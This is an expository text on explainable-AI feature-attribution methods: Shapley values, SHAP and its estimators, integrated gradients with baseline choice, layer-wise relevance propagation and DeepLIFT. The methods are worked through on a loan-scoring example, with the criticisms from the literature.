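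Covert and colleagues describe several ways to make removal more realistic and what each one assumes:

| Repair | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Draw replacements from the whole dataset | The features are independent of each other |
| Insert average values | The features are independent and the model is linear |
| Draw from a fitted statistical distribution | The data follow that distribution |
| Fill the gap with a generative model | The generator has learned how the missing part depends on the rest |
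| Train a second model to imitate the first on incomplete inputs | The imitation is accurate |
| Train the original model with features missing | The developer can still change the training |

Covert and colleagues favour replacing removed features with values drawn from cases that match the remaining features. They prove that this is the only kind of removal consistent with both the laws of probability and the true distribution of the data. They also cite work by Agarwal and Nguyen, who filled in removed features with generated content in occlusion and LIME and got better results on many measures.

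This approach can hide what the model uses. If a short history and high utilization always occur together, every matching applicant with high utilization also has a short history, so removing history changes nothing. The same is true of utilization. Each gets 0 in both versions, even though the formula uses both features. Amoukou and Brunel describe the choice, which other researchers had already debated, as being true to the model or true to the data. A developer looking for a fault may need to know how the model treats unusual files. Someone who wants to know how much a feature adds to the information already in the file has more reason to use realistic replacements. Sarpong and Commey note that drawing replacements from the whole dataset and drawing them from matching cases give the same result only if the features are independent, which is unlikely in a credit report.

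Some models allow a more direct form of removal. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) points out that convolutional networks need a complete grid of pixels, so something has to fill each gap, and that blacking pixels out biases the predictions. A vision transformer instead processes an image as a set of patches, each labelled with its position. The researchers removed part of an image by leaving out its patches, so they didn't have to fill the gap. This only works with models that accept incomplete sets of patches, and an image with gaps may still be unusual for a transformer trained only on complete images.

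## Shapley values and SHAP

The effect of removing a factor depends on which other factors are still in the loan file. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging the factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members.

### Adding the factors in every order

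The Shapley calculation starts with the reference applicant, who has none of the four factors and scores 0. It adds the factors one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the score. In the "both" version, adding history, utilization, delinquency and inquiries in that order gives credits of 0, 4, 3 and 2.5. If utilization is added before history, history gets the 4 instead. Each of these two factors is added after the other in half of the 24 possible orders, so each gets an average credit of 2. In the "either" version, whichever of the two is added first gets the 4, so each again averages 2.

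| | History | Utilization | Delinquency | Inquiries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effects, "both" version | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Removal effects, "either" version | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Shapley values, both versions | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |

The credits add up to 9.5 in every order, so their averages do too. But two rules that work in opposite ways have the same Shapley values. A different formula would not help, because once delinquency has 3 points and inquiries 2.5, four are left for history and utilization. These two play identical roles, so any division that adds up to 9.5 and treats them alike must give them 2 each.

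This matters to an applicant who wants to know what to change. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who scores above 6. In the "both" version, lowering her utilization would bring her score to 5.5 and get her the loan, while clearing the delinquency would leave her at 6.5. Yet the Shapley values rank delinquency first and utilization tied for last. In the "either" version, lowering her utilization would achieve nothing, but utilization still has a Shapley value of 2.

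Many orders place the same set of features ahead of a given feature, so it is quicker to go through the sets. Write *v*(*S*) for the score when only the features in *S* are present, and *n* for the number of features. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With four factors, it is 1/4 when *S* is empty or contains all three others, and 1/12 for each of the six sets in between.

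The Banzhaf value, which LIME approaches when its width is very large, gives all eight sets the same weight. Like the Shapley value, it is 2 for history and utilization, but the two methods differ when more than two features interact. If a penalty of 6 points applied only when all three factors were present, the Shapley value would give each factor 2 points, while the Banzhaf value would give each 1.5 and leave 1.5 unassigned.

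### Four axioms

Game theorists call *v* a game and the features its players. Shapley's formula is the only one that meets four conditions, or axioms, in every game:

- Completeness: the shares add up to the score minus the score at the reference.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set of other features get the same share.
- Dummy: a feature that makes no difference to any set gets 0.
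- Linearity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

Linearity carries the uniqueness result. In the proof set out in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), the building blocks are games that pay a fixed amount if every member of some group is present, and nothing otherwise. Outsiders never matter in such a game, so they get 0. The members are interchangeable, so they split the payment equally. The first three axioms settle this by themselves. Every other game is a weighted sum of these simple ones, and linearity then fixes its shares as well. Multiplying out the "either" version shows how:

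score = 4*h* + 4*u* − 4*hu* + 3*d* + 2.5*i*

History gets 4 from the first term and −2 from the third, for a total of 2. Utilization also gets 2, with 4 from the second term and −2 from the third.

Without linearity, other divisions are possible, such as one that Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) describe in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. It gives dummies nothing and splits the total equally among the other factors. In the loan example every factor would get 2.375, which hides that delinquency adds more than inquiries. So linearity is hard to give up when effects just add. It is also convenient for a model that averages many smaller models, because their attributions can be averaged in the same way.

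The linearity axiom is harder to defend when features interact. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". In the "either" version, linearity treats the lender's single penalty as two penalties of 4 and a rebate of 4 for anyone who incurs both. A person who wants an explanation has no particular reason to accept this breakdown, and anyone who rejects it can no longer argue that the Shapley value is the only acceptable method.

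Kumar and colleagues also describe a model that multiplies its features together. If the features are independent and average zero, each gets an equal share of the score whatever its value. Inputs of 10, 2 and 0.5, for example, give a score of 10, and each gets 3.33. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, because replacing any one of the inputs with its average brings the score to 0, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which feature to change.

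Lundberg and Lee justified SHAP with different axioms, based on a 1985 result by Young. The main one is consistency: if a model changes so that a feature makes at least as much difference as before to every set, its attribution must not fall. Symmetry must also be assumed, although Lundberg and Lee argued that their other conditions made it redundant. Without it, a rule that always adds the features in one fixed order also satisfies their three conditions, and in the "both" version it would give history 0 and utilization 4. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) includes a restricted form of symmetry in its proof of uniqueness. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) instead drops symmetry, arguing that the standard axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models. Its method can restrict the average to orders in which causes come before their effects.

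### How SHAP turns a model into a game

Most models need a complete input, so the score when only some features are present has to be defined. SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations) defines it as the model's average score over inputs that have the same values for those features as the input being explained. When no features are present, this is the model's average prediction. SHAP values therefore explain why the applicant's score differs from the average. The loan example so far has instead compared her with an applicant who has no adverse factors.

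If 10% of applicants have a delinquency, independently of the other factors, hers gets 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 instead of 3.

The change of reference also gives the two versions of the loan example different attributions. Suppose short history and high utilization are independent and each occurs in 30% of applicants. Each feature then gets 1.82 in the "both" version and 0.98 in the "either" version. The second is smaller because 51% of applicants incur the "either" penalty, so her score is closer to the average. The attributions still don't reveal the rule, because an "either" penalty of 7.43 points would also give each feature 1.82.

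*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) recommends using a single fixed reference instead and calls the result Baseline Shapley. This version gives (2, 2, 3, 2.5). Shanklin and colleagues report that the bank procedure for choosing refusal reasons uses it.

### KernelSHAP

The exact formula needs the score for every set of features. Four features have 16 sets, but 30 have more than a billion. KernelSHAP, which works with any model, estimates the values from a sample:

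1. Choose some sets of features to keep.
2. For each set, fill in the absent features with values from other inputs, run the model and average the scores.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts these averages from which features were kept, and give each set of *k* features the weight (*n* − 1) / [C(*n*,*k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*)], where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of sets of that size.
4. Report the coefficients.

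KernelSHAP is LIME with different weights, which are largest for sets that keep almost all or almost none of the features. With four features, the weights are 1/4 for sets of one or three and 1/8 for sets of two. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, so the linear model must exactly match the average prediction for the first and the applicant's own score for the second. LIME does not guarantee that its linear model will match the applicant's score.

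Lundberg and Lee proved that regression over all sets with these weights gives the Shapley values. The computing time grows as 2ⁿ + *n*³, so in practice people use a sample of sets. Even then, 1,000 sets with 100 fillings each take 100,000 runs of the model. In Lundberg and Lee's tests, fitting all the values together needed fewer runs than estimating each feature's value separately.

### TreeSHAP and faster estimators

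TreeSHAP is for models made of decision trees, which are common in lending. It avoids going through the sets of features one by one, because the score depends only on which leaf an input reaches, and reaching a leaf depends only on the few features along its path. When a tree splits on an absent feature, the original algorithm follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples took each. The running time is proportional to the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the depth. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) describes a later version that fills in absent features from a set of background inputs instead.

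The background version is slower when the background set is large. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025; AAAI 2026) introduced WOODELF, an algorithm that speeds up this version by using a link between trees and Boolean logic. On the datasets tested, WOODELF was 16 to 31 times faster than the best earlier methods on ordinary processors and 24 to 333 times faster on graphics processors. It can also compute Banzhaf values and the version based on training counts. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) extends it to deep trees.

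For other models, recent work tries to get more accurate estimates from the same number of runs. One established technique, paired sampling, always uses a set of features together with the set of all the other features. The loan example suggests why this helps. In the "both" version, the order history, utilization, delinquency, inquiries credits history with 0, and the reverse order credits it with 4. The average, 2, is exactly history's Shapley value. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds terms for interactions between features to KernelSHAP's linear model. Its estimates were more accurate than those from KernelSHAP or from sampling random orders.

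Another approach uses the results so far to decide which set to try next. *ShaplEIG* (2026) does this, but its calculations between runs take so long that it suits only models that are slow to run. *ShapleyOG* (2026) makes these calculations up to 1,634 times faster. Given the same total time, it was more accurate on average than non-adaptive methods when each run took at least a tenth of a second and several thousand runs were enough.

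### The dispute over absent features

SHAP has to replace absent features with other values, and faster algorithms don't settle which values to use. SHAP's definition averages the model's output over values from similar cases. These averages are hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee approximated them by drawing the absent features' values independently of the known ones. Other researchers then disagreed about whether this shortcut was a flaw or an improvement.

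*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with two features. In a loan version of it, each applicant's file contains delinquency flags *a* and *b* from two credit bureaus. The flags always match, and half of all applicants have them. The model's score is *a*, and it doesn't use *b*. For an applicant with both flags, the score is 1 and the average is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the features.

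If the absent flag's value is drawn independently, knowing *b* leaves the expected score at 0.5, so *a* gets all the credit. If the value is drawn from similar cases, knowing *b* reveals that *a* is also 1, which raises the expected score to 1. Whichever flag is added first then gets 0.5, and the other gets 0. Averaged over both orders, each flag gets 0.25, so *b* gets half the credit even though the score doesn't depend on it.

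This doesn't break the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the game rather than the model. Under similar-case filling, adding *b* to the empty set changes the value, so *b* isn't a dummy in the game even though the model ignores it. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that there are so many ways to turn a model into a game that calling the Shapley value unique becomes meaningless.

Janzing and colleagues defend independent filling with a causal argument. A program's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. To find the effect of an input, one sets it to a value and leaves the others as they would have been, which means drawing them without regard to that value. On this view, SHAP's original approximation was right even though its definition was wrong, so attempts to approximate the definition more accurately make the explanation worse.

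A third option brings in causes outside the program. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) sets the known features by intervention and lets the effects spread to the absent ones. If the first bureau copies its flag from the second, then setting *b* changes *a*, and *b* deserves some credit. The possible answers for the two flags are:

| Method | Credit for *a* | Credit for *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Independent filling | 0.5 | 0 |
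| Similar cases | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Causal, if *a* determines *b* | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causal, if *b* determines *a* | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Asymmetric, if *b* determines *a* | 0 | 0.5 |

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two variants of independent filling: drawing all the absent features together, which keeps their links to one another, and drawing each separately, which breaks those links too. Another variant draws only from inputs that got a particular output. For example, if the values come from approved loan applicants, the explanation compares the applicant with people who got the loan.

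Kumar and colleagues call the choice between independent filling and filling from similar cases a catch-22. Independent filling creates inputs unlike the real data, and a developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated when scoring real applicants but not when scoring the artificial ones KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair.

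Similar-case filling requires a second model of how the features depend on one another. The result also depends on which features someone chooses to list. Suppose short history and high utilization are rare and independent, so that each gets an attribution of about 2 in the "both" version. If the file lists utilization twice, the attribution for history rises to about 2.67 and the attribution for each copy of utilization falls to about 0.67, even though no applicant's score changes.

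### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages, and measured how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much further when the Shapley values were computed with independent filling. This was almost guaranteed, because a logistic regression is linear in its log-odds, so a feature's Shapley value under independent filling is exactly how far the log-odds fall when that feature is set to its average. The test shows what independent filling measures, but it doesn't show that an applicant could make those changes.

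Their second test used gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a group of correlated ones. Ranking genes with similar-case filling recovered more of the 40 than independent filling did. But they got a comparable improvement by using independent filling on a different linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the similar-case calculation took six hours.

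Chen and colleagues also see a use for crediting features the model never reads. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Similar-case filling credited body mass index, which was not an input. It could also expose a lender's model that reconstructs a protected characteristic from other features, although they note that simpler correlation checks can do this too. They conclude that independent filling is better for most explanations, because the aim is usually to explain the model. This seems right for a refused applicant, even though independent filling can give the model inputs unlike its training data.

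### Do Shapley values measure importance?

One objection to Shapley values, whichever way features are filled in, is that they are a poor guide to action. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with one feature and the score 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Someone with *x* = 1 scores 2 and the average score is 0, so the feature has a Shapley value of +2. That person might conclude that raising *x* further would raise the score, but 2 is already the maximum.

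Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) show in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* that Shapley values can give an irrelevant feature more credit than a relevant one. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing the values of those features guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were dropped. They also prove that changing a prediction with as few changes as possible never requires changing an irrelevant feature. In their view, an irrelevant feature should therefore get no credit.

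Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, show this with a small regression tree. Each of two features is 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1. If it is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0. For an input with both features at 1, the first feature alone guarantees the output. With all four inputs equally likely, the values of the sets are:

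| Features known | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| First | 1 |
| Second | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

The first feature contributes 0.25 if it is added first and −0.25 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0. The second feature contributes 0.5 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The first feature's value of 0 is calculated correctly, but it doesn't mean that the feature didn't matter.

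Huang and Marques-Silva checked how often something similar happens in two published decision trees. An irrelevant feature had a larger Shapley value, ignoring signs, than some relevant feature for 19.7% of the 768 possible inputs to a medical tree and for 16.8% of the 486 possible inputs to a tree that judges ripeness. In five other classifiers, the rate ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. These rates include mild cases, such as one patient for whom the absence of petechiae (small spots on the skin) was irrelevant but had a Shapley value of −0.14, while two relevant features had values of 0.04 each. Age, which belonged to both of the minimal sufficient sets, still had the largest value, 0.36. The calculations treated every combination of symptoms as equally likely, which is not true of real patients.

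*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls Shapley values for explanation, and every tool based on them, "fundamentally flawed". The obvious defence is that sufficiency and average contribution are different questions, so their answers need not match. Huang and Marques-Silva report this objection and reply that a number is bound to mislead people if it can be 0 for a decisive feature and large for a useless one. To the complaint that their examples are contrived, they reply that one counterexample is enough to refute a theory. That is a fair response to the claim that the axioms guarantee a measure of importance, which some still come close to making. Deng and colleagues, for example, write that uniqueness provides "strong theoretical justification" for the faithfulness of Shapley values. The response is less convincing against someone who claims only that the numbers are average contributions.

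The critics have since narrowed their objection to the game that SHAP uses. Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley value but propose games based on sufficiency. In the simplest such game, a set of features is worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the small tree, this game gives all the credit to the first feature.

Applied to the loan refusal with the limit at 6 points, this game gives different shares for the two versions. In the "both" version, guaranteeing a refusal takes three factors, including history and utilization. Those two get 5/12 each, while delinquency and inquiries get 1/12 each, which reverses the order of the SHAP-style shares. In the "either" version, it takes one of history and utilization plus one of delinquency and inquiries, and each of the four factors gets 1/4. These shares describe the refusal at that limit, whereas (2, 2, 3, 2.5) describes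 the score, so a lender who moved the limit would have to recompute the refusal shares.

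## Integrated gradients and relevance propagation

Shapley values depend only on the model's inputs and outputs, and estimating them can take thousands of runs. Methods that use a neural network's gradients or the values inside its layers can divide the whole score among the inputs with less computation.

### Integrated gradients

The gradient at the applicant's own file misses saturation because it describes only one point. Integrated gradients follows the score all the way from the reference to the input. It moves every feature from its reference value towards its actual value at the same rate, so the path is a straight line. If the input is *x*, the reference is *x*′ and *t* is the fraction of the way covered, the attribution of feature *i* is

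IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′)) d*t*

This is how far the feature moves, multiplied by its average derivative along the line.

In the loan example, all four factors equal *t* along the path. The derivative for history in the "both" version is 4*u*, which rises from 0 to 4 and averages 2. In the "either" version it is 4(1 − *u*), which falls from 4 to 0 and also averages 2. The same holds for utilization, so integrated gradients gives both versions the attributions (2, 2, 3, 2.5). These are also the Shapley values for this reference, so neither method distinguishes the two rules here.

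The two methods can disagree even about yes-or-no features. If the lender writes 4*h*²*u* instead of 4*hu*, the Shapley values stay at 2 each, but integrated gradients gives history 2.67 and utilization 1.33, because its path passes through fractional values of *h*, where *h*² and *h* differ.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. A very short step along the path changes the score by the sum, over all features, of each feature's derivative times its movement. Adding up the steps gives the whole change in score. Integrated gradients groups the same terms by feature instead of by step, so the attributions add up to the same total.

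Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at evenly spaced points. With 20 points, each taken at the end of its step, history and utilization get 2.1 each in the "both" version, and the total is 9.7 instead of 9.5. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the change in score, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend comparing the total with the change in score and adding steps if the two differ. This check can miss errors that cancel out. In the "either" version, the same 20 points give 1.9 each, so a model with one penalty of each kind would pass the check even though four attributions were slightly wrong.

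Any other smooth path from the reference to the input also satisfies completeness. For example, moving the features one at a time gives the same credits as the Shapley calculation for that one order. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by arguing that interchangeable features should get equal credit. Counterexamples were later found to their original claims of uniqueness, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give four corrected sets of axioms in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

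### A black reference and a black object

The first factor in the formula, *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ, is zero for any feature that has its reference value. If the reference is a black image, a black pixel therefore gets no credit, however much the network depends on it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) demonstrates this with a photograph of a killer whale. The network labelled it correctly, but the map did not highlight the black parts of the whale.

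A two-pixel picture shows the effect. The object is a black pixel with brightness 0, and the background is a white pixel with brightness 1. The score is the background's brightness minus the object's, which is 1.

| Reference | Score at the reference | Credit to the object | Credit to the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pixels black | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both pixels mid-grey | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both pixels white | 0 | 1 | 0 |

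The model is linear and each row adds up correctly, yet the credit moves entirely from one pixel to the other.

Developers often justify a reference by its neutral output. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of networks that look for patterns in molecules, uses an input of zeros because none of its 14 networks detects a pattern in it. A neutral output makes it reasonable to read the attributions as shares of the whole output, but it doesn't single out one reference, since all three in the table score 0. Sundararajan and colleagues also ask that the reference contain no signal, because someone could slightly alter a picture of a microscope so that it scores zero for "elephant". If that picture were the reference, traces of the microscope could appear in the map.

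Zero can also be a meaningful value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If the reference is all zeros and a patient's level is recorded as 0, blood sugar receives no attribution, even though that level is fatal.

Alternative baselines also have faults. A blurred copy of the photograph favours fine detail over smooth areas, because smooth areas barely change when blurred. Using the image furthest in colour from the original avoids ignoring any particular colour, but that image contains a lot of information about the original. Random noise can match a pixel by chance, which is a reason to average the attributions over many noise images.

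The choice of reference affects how well integrated gradients scores. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested maps for 500 photographs by deleting and inserting pixels in order of their attribution. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a reference of zeros, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy, where higher is better.

Some researchers have instead blamed the straight path from the reference to the input, since it passes through unnaturally dark pictures, and have used image generators to find a curved path through more realistic ones. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) point out in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* that these methods change the reference as well as the path. If the reference and input stay fixed, a new path can only move credit between features, and it changes nothing if the features' effects simply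 add up.

Experiments on three image datasets and two classifiers tested the two choices separately. Straightening the generated paths left the maps as good or better. Straight paths from random noise, averaged over several noise images, ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures and second on the other two. The measures are open to dispute, as a later section explains, but the comparison is good evidence that the earlier gains came mostly from dropping the black reference.

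### Gradient times input

Gradient times input requires less computation because it takes the gradient only at the input, then multiplies it by the input's values. This treats the network as if it were linear between the input and zero, so Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, say that the method has an implicit reference of all zeros.

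Multiplying the gradient by the input changes what the attribution measures. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradient, 1.05 and 10, shows where an extra pound would raise the prediction most. For someone with £100,000 in the first investment and £1,000 in the second, gradient times input gives £105,000 and £10,000, which is how much each investment contributes to the prediction.

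In the loan example, every factor is 1, so gradient times input equals the plain gradient, which doesn't add up to the score. It therefore isn't complete in general.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) calls the amount that reaches each unit its relevance. The paper's central requirement, called conservation, is that the relevances in each layer should add up to the score.

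The basic rule divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to it. If unit *i* has the value *x*ᵢ and its connection to unit *j* has the weight *w*ᵢⱼ, it contributes *z*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ. With *z*ⱼ as the total before the activation function, unit *i* receives

*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = (*z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) × *R*ⱼ

and its own relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the units above it.

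An example network has inputs *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 1. Its two hidden units are ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) = 3 and ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 1. The output is twice the first hidden unit plus the second, which is 7.

1. The hidden units contributed 6 and 1 to the output, so their relevances are 6 and 1.
2. The inputs contributed 2 and 1 to the first hidden unit. Its relevance of 6 splits into 4 and 2.
3. The inputs contributed 2 and −1 to the second hidden unit. Its relevance of 1 splits into 2 and −1.
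4. The first input's relevance is 4 + 2 = 6, and the second's is 2 − 1 = 1.

Gradient times input gives the same answer. Both ReLUs are active, so near this input the network computes 2(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 3*x*₁ + *x*₂. The gradient is (3, 1), and multiplying each component by its input gives 6 and 1.

The match holds for the basic rule whenever ReLU is the network's only non-linear function. Ancona and colleagues show that the basic rule is a gradient calculation that replaces the slope of each activation function with the function's output divided by its input. For a ReLU, both are 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it isn't. For the S-shaped function tanh, they differ. At an input of 2, the slope is 0.07 and the ratio is 0.48.

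If the ReLU network also has no biases (constants added to a unit's total), integrated gradients with a zero reference gives the same result. Shrinking the whole input towards zero then leaves the same units active, so the gradient stays constant along the path.

Biases complicate conservation. If the first hidden unit were ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) = 2 and had a relevance of 2, the rule would give the inputs relevances of 2 and 1, which add up to 3 instead of 2. The bias accounts for the remaining −1, which the user has to leave out of the map or spread over the inputs.

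Bach and colleagues tested the basic rule on handwritten digits. When they looked for evidence that a 2 was a 6, the lower part of the digit had positive relevance, but the negative relevance of the upper arc, which a 6 lacks, outweighed it. A later section covers the method's best-known discovery, a classifier that recognized horses partly by a watermark.

They emphasize that the method doesn't need a second input to compare with. But it still measures contributions from zero, so an input with the value 0 gets no relevance. In one experiment, they rescaled the digits' pixel values to run from −1 to 1 so that the network could use both black and white pixels as evidence.

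### The epsilon and alpha-beta rules

The basic rule becomes unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. If a unit with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of 10 and −9.9, its total is 0.1 and its inputs get relevances of 100 and −99. The epsilon rule moves the total away from zero by a small constant ε before dividing. With ε = 0.1, the inputs get 50 and −49.5. These values are smaller, but they sum to 0.5, so half the unit's relevance is lost.

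The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. It divides α times the unit's relevance among the positive ones and −β times it among the negative ones, with α − β = 1. The common setting α = 1, β = 0 discards negative contributions. In the small network, this setting gives all the relevance of the second hidden unit to the first input, and the final attributions are 5 and 2 instead of 6 and 1.

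Both results add up to 7. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that conservation allows many solutions, some of them poor. If one input contributes 5 and another −3, a rule that splits the total of 2 in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution gives them 1.25 and 0.75. The total is correct, but the input that lowered the score appears to have raised it.

Users also combine different propagation rules within one network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies relevance propagation to images of tissue, using the epsilon rule in the final layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below.

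### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, propagates differences from a reference input backward through the network. It runs the network once on the reference and once on the actual input, and records how much each unit changed. For an activation function, its Rescale rule replaces the slope with the change in output divided by the change in input. Multiplying these ratios and the weights back through the layers gives each input's contribution per unit of change.

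This solves the saturation in the "either" version. A network can compute that penalty as 4(1 − ReLU(1 − *h* − *u*)). Between the reference and the applicant, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the output changes half as much as the input. History and utilization therefore get 2 points each, even though the gradient is zero.

DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in attribution. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(*x* − 10) and *x* rises from just below 10 to 10.1. The output rises from 0 to 0.1, but the attribution that gradient times input gives *x* jumps from 0 to 10.1, with −10 assigned to the bias. DeepLIFT with a zero reference attributes 0.1 to *x*.

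The Rescale rule can misassign credit when one input to a unit cancels another. If a network computes the smaller of 1 and 3, the rule gives all the credit to the 1, as integrated gradients does. A second rule, RevealCancel, averages the effect of the positive changes in a unit's input with and without the negative changes, and does the same for the negative changes. In this example, it gives each number half the credit, as the Shapley value does.

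Shrikumar and colleagues tested this on artificial DNA sequences whose label depended on whether two short patterns were both present. Integrated gradients, gradient times input and the Rescale rule sometimes missed one of the patterns. Using RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer corrected this.

For the small network with a zero reference, the methods give:

| Method | First input | Second input | Total |
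|---|---|---|---|
| Basic relevance rule, gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT with Rescale | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Alpha-beta rule with α = 1, β = 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| DeepLIFT with RevealCancel, Shapley values | 5.5 | 1.5 | 7 |
| Removing one input | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Ancona and colleagues describe DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule as a one-step approximation to integrated gradients that was usually good in their tests. The approximation failed in recurrent networks that multiply units together, where DeepLIFT's attributions need not add up to the change in score.

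### Is a backward pass a record of the computation?

The argument for going through the layers is that relevance propagation explains a decision using the network's actual weights and the value each unit took on that run, without feeding the network any artificial pictures. It also produces intermediate results. In the small network, a developer can see from the hidden layer's relevances of 6 and 1 that the first hidden unit supplied most of the score, which they couldn't learn by comparing inputs and outputs.

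Most of this detail is lost by the time the relevance reaches the inputs. The second input's relevance of 1 combines +2 through one hidden unit with −1 through the other, but a heat map shows only the 1. The forward pass also doesn't determine how to divide a unit's value among its inputs. From the same weights and values, the basic rule gives the two inputs relevances of 6 and 1, while the alpha-beta rule gives them 5 and 2.

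Sundararajan and colleagues object that the result can depend on how a network is built. They give two networks that have the same output for every input:

- ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁) − 1 − ReLU(*x*₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁ − 1) − ReLU(*x*₂))

For inputs of 3 and 1 and a reference of zeros, both networks output 1. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule assigns the inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in both, because its scores depend only on the function a network computes, and the two networks compute the same function.

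Whether this is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. A borrower who was refused a loan would rightly object if the reasons she was given depended on which of two equivalent networks the lender used. An engineer studying the networks' internal steps might want different explanations for different steps, but would also need to know which steps caused the difference, and two numbers per network don't show that.

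A more serious problem is that some rules produce maps that barely reflect the layers that make the final decision. Deng and colleagues write layer-wise methods as a product of matrices, one per layer, that carries relevance from the output to the input. With α = 1 and β = 0, these matrices have no negative entries. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, prove that under mild conditions a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix that can produce only one pattern. The later layers can then change the map's overall strength, but not which pixels stand out.

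Repeated mixing causes this. Suppose every layer has two units, and each passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one third to the other unit in that lower layer. If all the relevance starts on the left, then after five layers 50.2% is on the left and 49.8% on the right. If it all starts on the right, the figures are reversed. The starting point, which might represent "cat" or "dog", has almost no effect on the result.

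The theorem concerns an infinite chain, so Sixt and colleagues also measured the effect in real image networks, using 200 photographs. The rules that converge produced almost identical maps for the correct label and a randomly chosen one. In one photograph, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were also almost identical. The setting α = 2, β = 1 also converged. Larger values helped in one of the networks but made the maps noisy.

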